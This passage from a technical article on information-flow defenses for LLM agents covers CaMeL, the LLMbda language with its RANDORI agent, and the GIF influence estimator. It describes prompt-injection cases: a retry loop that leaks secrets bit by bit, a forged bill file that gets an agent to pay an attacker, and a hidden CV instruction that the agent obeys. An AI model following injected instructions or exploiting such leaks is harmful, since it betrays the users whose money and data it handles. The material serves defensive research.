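The other leak comes from the ordinary Python loop around CaMeL's interpreter. The loop starts a new attempt when one fails. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit. The interpreter doesn't track labels across attempts, so an attacker could extract a 32-bit number in 32 attempts.

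### Noninterference between distributions

Garby and colleagues designed a programming language for agents, LLMbda, and proved a form of noninterference for every program in it, including programs that a language model writes while the agent runs. They checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean.

Because the model's answers are random, the theorem compares distributions. Take two starting states that look the same to an observer, and let μ(y) and ν(y) be the probabilities that the observer sees result y. These may add up to less than 1, because a program can run forever or the system can stop it. The theorem states that some ω exists with

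μ(y) ≤ ω(y) and ν(y) ≤ ω(y) for every y, and the sum of all ω(y) ≤ 1.

If both programs always finish, μ and ν must be equal. Otherwise, their statistical distance is at most the average of the programs' probabilities of not finishing. For example, suppose the observer sees "yes" with probability 0.5 and "no" with probability 0.4 under μ, and 0.6 and 0.3 under ν, so each program fails to finish with probability 0.1. The larger probabilities for each answer, 0.6 and 0.4, add up to exactly 1, so the condition holds, and the distance is 0.1, the largest the theorem allows. If the probabilities were 0.7 and 0.2 under μ and 0.5 and 0.4 under ν, the larger ones would add up to 1.1 and the condition would fail.

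The proof constructs ω from a modified execution that skips every computation with a hidden label and uses an empty result instead. This execution doesn't depend on the secrets, so it gives the same ω for both starting states. Skipping a computation can only make a program finish more often, so ω is at least as large as μ and ν.

The language also has an "endorse" command, which relabels untrusted data as trusted. Without it, an agent could never pay a bill based on an untrusted file, even if the user wanted it to. Garby and colleagues prove that using this command never weakens the protection of secrets, though it does weaken the protection against untrusted data.

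RANDORI is an agent built in this language. With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of 48 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks (16 tasks, three runs each). CaMeL completed 32 without its policy checks and 18 with them. Because there are only 16 different tasks, these results are uncertain by about 20 to 25 percentage points in either direction. With two other models, RANDORI completed 5 or 6 fewer of the 48 runs when the "endorse" command was removed.

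Garby and colleagues cite a loss similar to CaMeL's for the system from *Language-Based Agent Control*, which dropped from 15 to 8 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks when its policies were switched on.

Attacks on RANDORI succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In most combinations of task and attack, the attack required tools that the agent's plan never used. In the other 47, the plan could in principle have carried out the attack. With each of the two other models, RANDORI resisted the attack in all 141 runs of these 47 combinations. The lower limit of the 95% interval for its true rate of resistance is still only 92.4%, because the three repetitions of each combination are not independent samples. Treating them as independent would have raised this limit to 97.3%.

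### What still leaks through permitted channels

Both successful attacks used a channel that the agent had deliberately opened. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described there, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent endorsed the file and paid the attacker. Labels cannot distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one if both come from the same source. CaMeL's developers found the same case in their own tests and excluded it from their threat model.

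A permitted message can also contain false information, like the spoiled summary in the email example. A policy that requires trusted text would prevent this, but it would also block every summary of outside emails.

Like basic self-composition, LLMbda's theorem lets a secret affect whether a program finishes. Repeated attempts could turn this into a large leak, as in CaMeL's retry loop. RANDORI avoids the problem by correcting its plan in a practice run with artificial data before using real data.

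### Measuring influence instead of tracking labels

Most of the false alarms come from the rule that every part of a prompt influences the whole answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much information each output carries about each input. In *GIF*, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) developed such an estimate for language models.

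GIF adds a small random disturbance to the embeddings of one passage in the prompt and asks how much the next token reveals about the disturbance. The exact answer is too expensive to compute, so GIF uses the model's derivatives. Let M be a matrix that describes how strongly each direction of disturbance changes the next-token probabilities. For disturbances with variance τ in every direction, the estimate is

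½·log det(I + τM),

where I is the identity matrix and det is the determinant. The estimate is 0 if no direction has an effect.

In one example, an agent screens job applicants, and one applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. The agent follows the instruction. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to this instruction, 27 bits to the employer's criteria and 16 to the rest of the text. A policy can then block the recommendation because most of the influence comes from an untrusted passage.

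Štorek and colleagues again use Lean to prove that the true information flow exceeds the estimate by at most an error that vanishes faster than τ as τ approaches 0. This guarantee covers tiny disturbances around one prompt, but not replacing the passage with different words, as an attacker would.

The formula also shows how a passage with a large effect can get a low score. For a choice between two tokens with probabilities q and 1 − q, M is proportional to q(1 − q). If an injected instruction makes the model 99.99% certain of its next token, this factor is 2,500 times smaller than at 50%, although removing the instruction might reverse the answer. Ranking passages by their scores, as Štorek and colleagues do in their tests, reduces this problem because the factor affects all passages alike.

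In tests on three agent benchmarks with six models, GIF found nearly all the passages responsible for attacks or privacy leaks. Scores from small models also helped identify influential passages in models up to 200 times larger, which is useful when a company does not publish its model's weights. These results support GIF as a detector, but neither they nor the local theorem rules out an attack that it would miss.
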